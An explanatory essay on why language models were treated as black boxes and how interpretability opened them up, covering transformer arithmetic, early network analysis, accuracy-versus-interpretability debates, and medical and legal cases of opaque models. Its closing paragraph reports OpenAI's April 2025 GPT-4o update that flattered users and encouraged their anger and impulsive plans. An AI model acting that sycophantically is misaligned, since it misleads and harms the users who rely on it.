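# The black-box view of language models, and how their internal computation was opened to inspection

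## What a language model consists of, and what "black box" means

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes the beginning of a passage and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A chatbot writes its replies by choosing one piece, adding it to the passage and repeating the computation. Nearly all such models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture for large language models.

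A black box is a system that people study only through its inputs and outputs, either because they cannot see inside it or because they do not understand what they see there. Anyone with a copy of a language model can see inside it, since they can print every number it contains and record every intermediate number it computes on the way to an answer. But the numbers have no labels. No documentation lists what the 3,000th number in the 40th layer stands for, because nobody chose its meaning. The black-box view is that studying such a network from outside is either the only option or sufficient.

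### From a prompt to a probability

Wollowski (2024), in *Transformers*, takes the prompt "Thanks for all the" and asks how probable "fish" is as the next word.

A separate program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. We will assume that each of the four words is one token. The model has a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and it looks up the four rows it needs. A row has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic.

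That row is the starting point of the token's residual stream, a running list of numbers from which every layer of the network takes its input and to which every layer adds its result. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the list for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what the layer's attention heads contribute, and $f_i^{l}$ is what its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a simple kind of network) contributes. Since each layer only adds, the final list equals the starting row plus everything the layers contributed. A layer can cancel earlier information only by adding its negative.

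Attention heads carry information from one token to another. At the token "the", a head computes a score for each token so far and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. It might give "Thanks" a share of 0.6 and spread the rest over the other three. It then extracts a short list of numbers (often 64 or 128) from each token's stream, averages these lists according to the shares, and adds the result to the stream of "the". Elhage and colleagues stress that separate weights determine which tokens a head takes information from and what information it takes. Each layer has many heads, which work in parallel.

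The MLP layer consists of neurons and works on one token at a time. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. The Stanford lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* give an example with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.87, and an S-shaped function called the sigmoid turns this into 0.70. A more common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so it would return 0.87. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, and a further set of weights converts their activations back into a list as long as the stream.

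After the last layer, the model multiplies the list at "the" by one more table of weights, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. To turn scores into probabilities it raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, and "help" scored 3, "fish" 2 and "memories" 1, the probabilities would come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. (These scores are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for a real vocabulary.)

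Training sets the weights, which begin as random numbers. The model predicts the next token at each position in a very large body of text, and receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If that token was "fish" and the model gave it a probability of 0.24, the penalty is about 1.4. The training program calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the penalty, moves all of them slightly, and continues with more text. Developers later adjust the weights further, using example conversations and ratings of answers. Nobody writes down what a particular weight is for at any stage. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

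After training, a language model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but the parts of the network produce new numbers, called activations, for every prompt.

### A network whose weights read as a rule

Some networks are small enough to read directly. Take a staircase lamp with two switches, A and B, each either down (0) or up (1). The lamp should be on when exactly one switch is up. Three ReLU neurons can do this:

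- C = ReLU(A + B)
- D = ReLU(A + B − 1)
- Lamp = ReLU(C − 2D)

C counts the switches that are up. D is above zero only when both are up, and in that case the last neuron subtracts two from the count. So the rule is "one or the other, but not both", which a reader can easily work out from the weights without running the network.

A different set of weights makes the lamp behave the same way. Let E = ReLU(A − B), F = ReLU(B − A), and Lamp = ReLU(E + F). E now detects "A up and B down", F detects the reverse, and neither counts anything.

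| A | B | C, D | Lamp, first network | E, F | Lamp, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Someone who could only flip the switches and watch the lamp could not tell the two networks apart. But the networks differ on inputs outside the table. If both switches could rest halfway, at 0.5, the first network would turn the lamp fully on and the second would leave it off. Barez and colleagues note that two language models can likewise behave identically in a test while one relies on robust features of the input and the other on shortcuts that fail outside the test.

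Very small transformers can be read in a similar way. Elhage and colleagues began with one that has no layers, only a table that turns tokens into lists and a table that turns lists into scores. Multiplying the two gives a single large table of which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer of attention heads and no MLP, the weights convert into further tables that show how an earlier token and the present token together make some next token more likely. These tables are still hard to read in full, since pairing every token with every other in a vocabulary of 50,000 gives 2.5 billion entries. But each entry has a plain meaning, because its row and its column are both tokens.

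In the lamp network, the weights on A and B meant something because a person had already decided that A and B were switches. Nobody makes that decision for the neurons inside a full-size model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights in 96 layers. Reading one weight a second would take about 5,500 years, and reading them faster would not make them easier to understand. A neuron in the 40th layer takes its inputs from a stream to which 39 earlier layers have contributed, and its weights are only as meaningful as those inputs.

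The entries of the residual stream also have no fixed meaning, even in principle. Suppose that in some model one entry, *a*, stood for "the text is French" and another, *b*, for "the text is a question", and that a later neuron computed 2*a* + 4*b*. If the earlier layers instead supplied *s* = *a* + *b* and *d* = *b* − *a*, and the later neuron's weights were 3 and 1, the neuron would receive the same total, because 3*s* + *d* = 2*a* + 4*b*. But neither entry would stand for French or for a question any more. Apart from a change of scale, this is a rotation of the two entries, and Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with all the weights that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. The architecture gives no reason to expect training to produce the version a human could read.

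Neurons inside an MLP layer are better candidates for units of the computation, as Barez and colleagues explain, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and mixing two of them in this way would change the result. A neuron is not necessarily a unit of meaning, though, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The neurons' outputs also have to fit into a much smaller number of entries in the stream. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber those entries by 100 to 1.

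### Four things that people call a black box

The phrase "black box" comes from electrical engineering. Petrick's *Building the Black Box* describes how cyberneticians (students of control and communication in machines and living things) adopted the idea in the 1950s and 1960s and used it in various senses. One of them, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, gave the classic treatment in 1956. An engineer receives a sealed box with input and output terminals and has to deduce what he can about its contents. Ashby mentioned a literal case in which a secret bomb-sight had developed a fault and someone had to decide whether to repair or scrap it without opening it. The engineer's data are a record of paired input and output states, and Ashby argued that anything the engineer can learn about the box is a reworking of this record.

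Some questions about a system therefore can't be answered from outside it. Ashby drew on Claude Shannon's work on relay circuits to show that indefinitely many different networks can produce any given behaviour, so an observer can't tell from the record of inputs and outputs which one is in the box. The two lamp networks are a simple example. Barez and colleagues define behavioural study much as Ashby did, as studying a model through pairs of inputs and outputs from a finite test set, and say that it treats the model as a black box. A model's written reasoning is also output, so it belongs in that record.

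For Ashby, whether something is a black box depends on who is observing it and by what means. He argued that even a bicycle is a black box, because the rider sees the chain but not the forces between atoms that hold the metal together, and rides perfectly well without knowing about them. With AI systems, at least four different things can keep an observer from seeing inside.

A system can be a black box because its owner offers an interface and keeps the rest private. It can also be one because a particular reader lacks the training to follow the code or algebra, even when the material is open. The sociologist Jenna Burrell described both kinds of opacity in her 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, and distinguished them from a third kind that remains even when everything is disclosed to an expert. She traced this third kind to the way machine learning works and the scale at which it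 operates. One of her examples was a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might look for horizontal bars and closed loops, but the network's internal units, though visible, did not divide the task into steps like these and had no known meaning.

Burrell's scheme has no separate category for a partly understood box, though many language models now fit that description. Researchers may have found a part of the network that retrieves a fact about Paris and confirmed that the answer depends on it. Barez and colleagues caution that such a finding can capture one real pathway but miss others that contribute to the same answer, so it is hard to know how complete the explanation is.

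Three examples show that a system can be a "black box" in one sense but not in another: a commercial model that customers reach only through an interface, a model such as Llama 3 whose weights anyone can download, and a decision tree with a million branches that sorts loan applications by tests such as whether the income is above 30,000.

| | Access withheld? | Needs a trained reader? | Parts lack known meaning? | Partly understood? |
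|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed commercial model | Yes, for customers | Yes | Yes, even for its developer | By its developer, for some behaviours |
| Open-weight model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some behaviours |
| Million-branch tree | No | Hardly | No | Each decision fully, the whole tree not at a glance |

If the owner of the closed model published its weights, only the first column would change. Outside researchers need the weights to record or alter activations, so closed weights are a serious practical obstacle for them. The company's own engineers have full access, but the numbers they see are still unlabelled. Courses in mathematics would help with the second column but not the third.

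The tree is the most useful of the three cases because it separates size from lack of meaning, and Burrell's third form combines the two. Nobody can keep a million branches in mind, but if the tree splits evenly, any one decision takes about 20 questions, which a clerk could read out to the applicant. A computer could also search the entire tree for branches that refuse a loan after asking about a postcode, because every branch's question is written in words. To run the equivalent search on a language model, someone would first have to find out which activations, if any, represent a postcode. So size alone doesn't seem to explain why language models are opaque, although it certainly makes inspecting them slower.

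### Interpretability, and two uses of "mechanistic"

Interpretability is the study of what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, which its outputs alone do not show. Barez and colleagues define it in much the same way. Interpretability methods differ in the access they need: black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods use its weights or activations.

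Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by the computation its internal parts carry out. Researchers disagree about how much this covers. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found a narrow technical use and a broad one. In the narrow use, the work has to identify causal mechanisms inside the network, so it must show that an internal part makes a difference to the output. In the broad use, any description of a model's weights or activations qualifies. (They also found people applying the label to the work of a particular research community, whatever its methods.)

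Surveys of the field also differ on what counts as mechanistic interpretability. Rai and colleagues adopt the broad definition. Barez and colleagues require both work on internals and causal claims backed by interventions, which are experiments that change something inside the model and observe the effect on its output. If a researcher showed that a simple classifier can tell from a model's activations whether a sentence is in the past tense, Rai and colleagues would count this as mechanistic interpretability, but Barez and colleagues would also want evidence that the model uses this information.

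Some researchers also require a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate the difference with induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern, for instance by predicting "B" after "ABABA". The heads attend to the token that followed an earlier "A". This account describes a causal mechanism in the narrow sense, but it would fail the stricter test because it doesn't explain how the model recognises that the input is a repeating pattern, or how it gets from attending to the earlier "B" to predicting another one.

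## How neural networks came to be treated as black boxes

The idea that people might build a machine without understanding its workings is nearly as old as the electronic computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing raised it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed testing a machine by whether it can pass for a human in written conversation. He estimated that about sixty programmers could write the program for such a machine in fifty years if none of their work was discarded, and thought it would be quicker to write a simple program and teach it. But the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", even if he could predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing used the teacher's ignorance to answer the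 objection, which goes back to Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do.

Turing was describing what a teacher would normally know, and someone who looked inside the machine might still learn more. When neural networks became practical to train in the 1980s, the people who trained them looked inside them.

### Small networks that people could read

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described how to calculate which way to move each weight during training. Much of their short paper is about what training produces inside a network. They argued that the hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the output, come to represent important features of the task, and they supported this claim by inspecting the weights.

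One of their networks receives a row of six inputs, each on (1) or off (0), and should turn its output on when the row is the same read from either end. No single input carries any evidence about this, so the network needs hidden units, and it has two. Training took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. With the scale and signs simplified, the hidden units ended up with these weights on the six inputs:

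- First unit: 1, 2, 4, −4, −2, −1
- Second unit: −1, −2, −4, 4, 2, 1

For the symmetrical row 1 0 1 1 0 1, the first unit receives a total of 1 + 4 − 4 − 1 = 0, and the second unit's total is also 0. Both units have a negative bias, so they stay off when their totals are 0, and the output turns on because its bias is positive. If the last input changes to 0, the first unit's total becomes 1, so it turns on and suppresses the output.

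With weights of 1, 2 and 4, the eight possible patterns in the left half give eight different totals, from 0 to 7, and only the mirror image in the right half can cancel a given total. If all the weights were 1 or −1, the asymmetric row 1 0 0 0 1 0 would also come to zero. In effect, the first unit treats each half as a binary number and subtracts one from the other. Like the staircase lamp, this network follows a rule that a person can state, but here training found the weights.

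A second network learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", it had to name the relative. Each of the 24 people had a separate input, so the input didn't show anyone's nationality or generation. Yet after training, one of the six hidden units that summarised each person mainly separated English from Italian, another encoded generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network learned from 100 of the 104 facts and got the other four right. Rumelhart and colleagues deliberately made it easier to interpret by shrinking every weight by 0.2% after each change, so that only useful weights stayed large.

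Other networks were less orderly. Mozer and Smolensky wrote in *Skeletonization* that anyone who opens up such a network sees only "a big pile of goo". Shultz and Elman found that diagrams of the weights mostly showed how complex the pattern was and how much it varied between networks that had learned the same problem.

Weights could also mislead, because they could reflect correlations in the training data more than what the network needed. Mozer and Smolensky trained a small network on four inputs. The first always matched the right answer, and the second had a correlation of 0.6 with it. The trained weights on these two inputs were 3.15 and 1.23, so a reader might conclude that the second input mattered more than a third as much as the first. But they calculated that removing the first input would raise the error by 5.36, while removing the second would raise it by close to zero.

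In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) examined networks whose individual units have no clear meaning. He complained of a tendency to feel that "distributed" entails "unanalyzable". His network predicted the next word in sentences such as "boys who mary chases feed cats", and it stored its memory of the earlier words in the activations of 70 hidden units. To predict "feed" rather than "feeds", it had to retain the fact that "boys" is plural while processing "mary chases".

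Elman looked for this fact with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Each direction is a weighted mix of all 70 units. The second direction tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural. For "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", the activations differed along this direction until the main verb, then converged because the subject's number no longer mattered. This shows that the information was present when it was needed to predict the verb, but not that the network used it.

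Some researchers converted networks into explicit machines called finite automata. An automaton has a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them as it reads each symbol. For example, an automaton with two states can check whether a string has an even number of 1s. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, reported that a network of Elman's type can learn to recognise strings from such a machine perfectly. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, recovered the machine from the network, even without prior knowledge of the grammar. Roughly, their method divides the possible activations into cells, treats each cell as a state and records which cell follows which after each symbol. Barez and colleagues count this work and Elman's as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability,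 although both predate the term.

### Rules from the outside, and a van on a bridge

Practical users wanted rules they could check. Andrews (1995) warned in *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules* that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some way to explain their decisions. Baron's *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* used "black boxes" for networks whose decisions nobody can explain.

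Many early extraction methods worked from the weights. Some assumed that each hidden unit behaved almost like an on/off switch, and they often produced too many rules to follow. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, a program that avoids these problems by ignoring the weights. It generates examples, runs the network on them, and grows a decision tree to match the network's answers. A branch may use a test such as "at least two of these three conditions hold", and in their experiments they allowed at most 15 tests per tree. The trees agreed with the networks on 86% to 96% of new cases. On the rest, the tree does not describe what the network does, which is a problem for post-hoc explanations generally. Craven and Shavlik wrote that TREPAN uses the network "as a black box", and they considered this an advantage because the program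 would work on any type of network.

Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network to drive the university's test van. His paper *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network with 960 inputs from a video camera, five hidden units and 30 outputs for steering directions. It learned to drive in under five minutes by imitating a person at the wheel. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, the vehicle suddenly swerved as it approached a bridge one day in 1991, and Pomerleau avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel. (The vehicle is a Humvee in the magazine and a modified Chevy van in his paper.) He then tested the network on many images and discovered that it had been using the grass beside the road to tell which way the road went, so it steered wrongly at the bridge.

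With only five hidden units, this was one of the more readable networks to do anything useful. After training it on a two-lane highway, Pomerleau could plot its weights and see diagonal bands that detected the yellow centre line and the white line at the right edge. But he could not tell from what the units detected on familiar roads that bridges would be a problem. In a later paper, he explained that so few units can encode only the features common in training, so they represent unusual scenes badly. Scientific American's account suggests that he found the fault by a black-box method, but only after the van had nearly crashed.

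### Why opacity became acceptable

The statistician Leo Breiman made the best-known argument for accepting opaque models. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided his profession into two cultures. Data modellers write an equation for how nature produced the data and estimate its coefficients. Algorithmic modellers treat that process as unknown and look for any function that predicts new cases well. Breiman thought statisticians had relied almost entirely on data models and had missed interesting problems as a result.

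Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Random forests, his own invention, combine the votes of many trees, and he gave them an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand the reasons for it. He used two medical data sets and a genetic one to argue that an accurate black box can yield more reliable information about how inputs relate to outputs than a data model can.

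In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network with 60 million weights, now known as AlexNet, in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses left out the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes this as the moment when engineers realised how much performance they could gain by accepting layers of internal variables that nobody had designed to be interpretable.

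Some researchers started looking inside neural networks almost at once. Barez and colleagues recount that Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found units that detected edges in the early layers of an AlexNet-style network, and units that responded to more complex patterns in deeper layers. Christian Szegedy and colleagues then cast doubt on interpreting individual units this way in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). A common way to interpret a unit was to collect the images that activated it most and see what they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions, which mix all the units in a layer, and found that the images had just as much in common. One random direction seemed to pick out dogs with brown heads. They concluded that meaning in the higher layers belongs to the space of activations as a whole rather than to individual units.

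This result is weaker than it may sound, because the authors judged the images by eye and looked only at the few with the highest activations. If a network gives similar images similar activations, the top images for almost any direction will resemble one another. So the experiment showed that a popular test could not distinguish units from random mixtures, but some units or directions could still matter much more than others.

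### The black-box view as an argument

Nobody seems to have set out the black-box view as a single argument. The version below is a reconstruction from what different people wrote, and few of them would have accepted all of it.

1. A network's parts have no meaning of their own.
2. Greater accuracy comes at the price of intelligibility.
3. Studying behaviour from outside is enough.
4. A large model is too big to reverse-engineer.

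If a network's parts mean nothing, or there are too many of them, people can only study the network from outside. If behavioural tests are enough, people don't need to look inside. And if interpretable models are always less accurate, replacing the network with one is unattractive.

The experiment with random directions is the best early evidence that a network's parts mean nothing, though Szegedy and colleagues did not go that far, since they thought the space as a whole was meaningful. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher, made the point more intuitively by comparing networks with brains. He told Scientific American that the first digit of your phone number is probably stored across a bunch of synapses, so there is no one place to look for it. Elman had the same difficulty with single units, but he found an interpretable direction.

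For accuracy at the price of intelligibility, the strongest statement is Breiman's, with its A+ and its F.

Hinton, who had helped interpret the family-tree network in 1986, strongly defended studying behaviour alone. In a 2018 interview with *Wired*, he said it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted on explanations of how AI systems work. People can't explain most of what they do either, he argued, and make up a story when asked to. If simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, he said, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. He proposed regulating systems by their performance and testing whether they are biased or likely to kill fewer people than a human would.

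*In defense of the black box* (2019), by the materials scientist Elizabeth Holm, made a more limited argument. She thought a black box was worth using when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the benefit of a right one, when it gives the best results available, or when its answers prompt people to investigate further. Her conditions leave room for demanding more in other cases. Hinton's proposal depends heavily on which experiments are chosen. For example, Pomerleau's van would have done well in a test on roads with grass verges.

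Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording put the argument from size most carefully in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network is much harder to understand than the code, because it has millions of weights that encode what it has learned about many kinds of object. If that information can't be compressed, any correct account of the whole network would be about as long as the network itself. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat made a similar point about human experts to Scientific American, saying that doctors need two decades to become good because no book contains everything they have to learn. This is a serious argument against a complete explanation, but, as with the million-branch loan tree, it has less force against explaining a single decision.

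### Does accuracy cost intelligibility?

In an early test, Craven and Shavlik compared the share of new cases classified correctly by neural networks, by decision trees from a standard program called C4.5, and by the trees that TREPAN extracted from the networks.

| Task | Network | Standard tree | Tree extracted from network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% |
| Promoters (DNA that starts the reading of a gene) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% |
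| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% |

The networks were the most accurate every time, as Breiman would have expected. But the trees extracted from them had fewer branching points than the standard trees, though often with more complicated tests at each, and closed between 29% and 80% of the accuracy gap between the standard trees and the networks. The apparent loss of accuracy from using an intelligible model was therefore partly due to how the standard program searched for a tree.

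In a 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and "use interpretable models instead". She argued that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth for tabular data, where each column already means something, such as age or income. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A search program found a short rule that predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, which was right only about two-thirds of the time. The example therefore doesn't show whether an interpretable model can match a black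 box that performs very well.

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, which is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman used it against data modellers, who could not tell which of these models had generated the data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) uses the same effect against Breiman's trade-off. If there are very many good models, some of them are likely to be simple, and modern computers can search for those far better than the machines of 2001 could. This argument seems right for many tabular datasets, but it does not guarantee that a simple model exists for every problem.

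She advised people to use a readable model from the start. Options include decision trees, short rule lists and the generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. In Bau's example, which predicts a person's income from the year, their age and their education, the age curve shows how age changes the prediction.

No comparable substitute existed for language. The "age" column in a table of defendants means the same thing in every row, but the seventh word of a passage can be anything. Its contribution also depends on the words around it, so a curve for "the seventh word" would be useless.

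Some language models were readable. An n-gram model counts how often each word has followed the previous few, and anyone can look up the count behind a prediction. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ different sequences of five, so most long sequences never occur in the text used for counting. On a benchmark of about a billion words that Ciprian Chelba and colleagues introduced in 2013, a five-word n-gram model had a perplexity of 67.6, meaning it was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing evenly among about 68 words. By 2016, Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues had reached 30.0 with a single neural network. Decision trees were also readable, but Bau notes that even their advocates reported worse results than n-gram models gave.

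To do better, a readable language model would need intermediate quantities that people could read, such as "the main subject is plural". Elman's network learned that one during training, but nobody knew how to write down the full set in advance. Barez and colleagues survey newer attempts to make language models interpretable by design, including training them with sparse weights, most of which are zero.

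## What it costs not to know why a model answered as it did

People used, or considered using, neural networks for their accuracy without knowing how the networks reached their answers. Some of the clearest evidence of the harm this can cause comes from medicine, where researchers found serious faults in models that had scored well.

### Errors behind good test scores

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The researchers scored each model by its AUC, which is the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, neural networks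 reached 0.86, while logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted factors, reached 0.77.

The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules, and one of them was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well enough to lower their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. If a hospital relied on the prediction to send them home, they would lose the treatment that had lowered their risk.

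Testing on patients whose records the researchers had kept out of training could not reveal the fault. Doctors had treated those patients the same way, so a model scored better if it rated asthmatics as low-risk. Caruana and colleagues say the networks had certainly learned the pattern too. The researchers could have confirmed this by changing "asthma" to "no asthma" in a patient's record and checking whether the predicted risk rose, but they would first have had to suspect that the model was treating asthma wrongly.

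The researchers knew several ways to repair the neural networks, such as retraining them without the asthma patients. They rejected the networks anyway because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but a person could correct it by changing one weight. The result was lost accuracy rather than harm to patients.

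Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalised additive model, with extra terms for a few pairs of inputs, on 14,199 patients from the project. The conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that it was as accurate as the best of the old networks. Its curves showed the asthma pattern again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that, as with asthma, these patients had received earlier and more aggressive care. Nobody had noticed these two patterns in the 1990s, so the researchers seem to have been right to worry about what else the networks had learned.

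Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a different kind of fault in networks that read chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, but only 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together, and it scored as follows on patients it had not seen:

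| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH combined | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the combined images than on the images from either hospital alone. In the combined data, Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the images with pneumonia, and the NIH about 80% of those without. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would score 0.861. The held-out test did not reveal the problem because its images came from the same two hospitals, so the hospital predicted pneumonia as well as it had in training.

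Zech and colleagues then showed that a network could use this clue. They trained another network to identify the hospital system, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, relying partly on the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture. They also built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems. When 5% of the patients from each system had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on held-out patients and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. Making the hospital a better clue therefore raised the score on held-out patients but lowered it in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital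 as a clue.

The researchers found this fault without tracing the pneumonia network's computation, but they needed images from a third hospital system. Data from another hospital system would not have been enough to reveal the asthma fault if hospitals everywhere sent asthmatics to intensive care. Zech and colleagues give a similar example, in which a network might detect a collapsed lung by recognizing the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. The network could score well at every hospital and still miss the condition in emergency patients who don't have a tube yet.

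### Decisions that people cannot contest

A person who loses a loan or goes to prison partly because of a model's output may want to argue that the model was wrong. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had seen his scores from COMPAS, the proprietary tool in Rudin's example. The company that sold COMPAS kept the weighting of the factors secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because Loomis could check the answers that went into the score. It ruled that judges may not let a score decide whether someone goes to prison, and that reports must warn them about the tool's limitations, including its secrecy. But the ruling did not require anyone to explain the calculation. Loomis would have gained more from disclosure than from research into neural networks, because the obstacle in his case was secrecy.

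Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, an American lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons, at least on request, and can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must be factors the lender considered, but it need not explain how or why each one counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. If the lender uses a scorecard that adds up points, it can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average. A neural network has no such list of points, so the lender needs a separate method to estimate which factors mattered, and if that estimate is wrong, the lender will give the applicant the wrong reasons.

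European law requires more. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a woman was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her showed very good credit standing, even though the assessment had treated her as not creditworthy.

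The court held that EU data protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would suffice. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

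A diagram of a network's internal computation would fail this test for the same reason a formula would. The company can find out how different data would have changed the result by running the model again with altered inputs, which is a black-box method. But the explanation also has to be true, and a few reruns may miss the factor that mattered. An account of the computation could therefore help a regulator check a simple explanation, even if it would be useless to the customer.

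The EU's AI Act contains another right to explanation, and the European Commission's *Article 86* gives its current text. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if an employee makes the final choice. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists employment, education and access to essential services among the areas covered. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't have to describe the system's internal computation either, but it still has to know what those main elements were.

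It isn't clear whether people can use this right yet. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act began to apply in general, but the right depends on these systems being classified as high-risk. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the classification rules until 2 December 2027 without postponing Article 86.

### Repairs without a known cause

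In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The update had done well in the company's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

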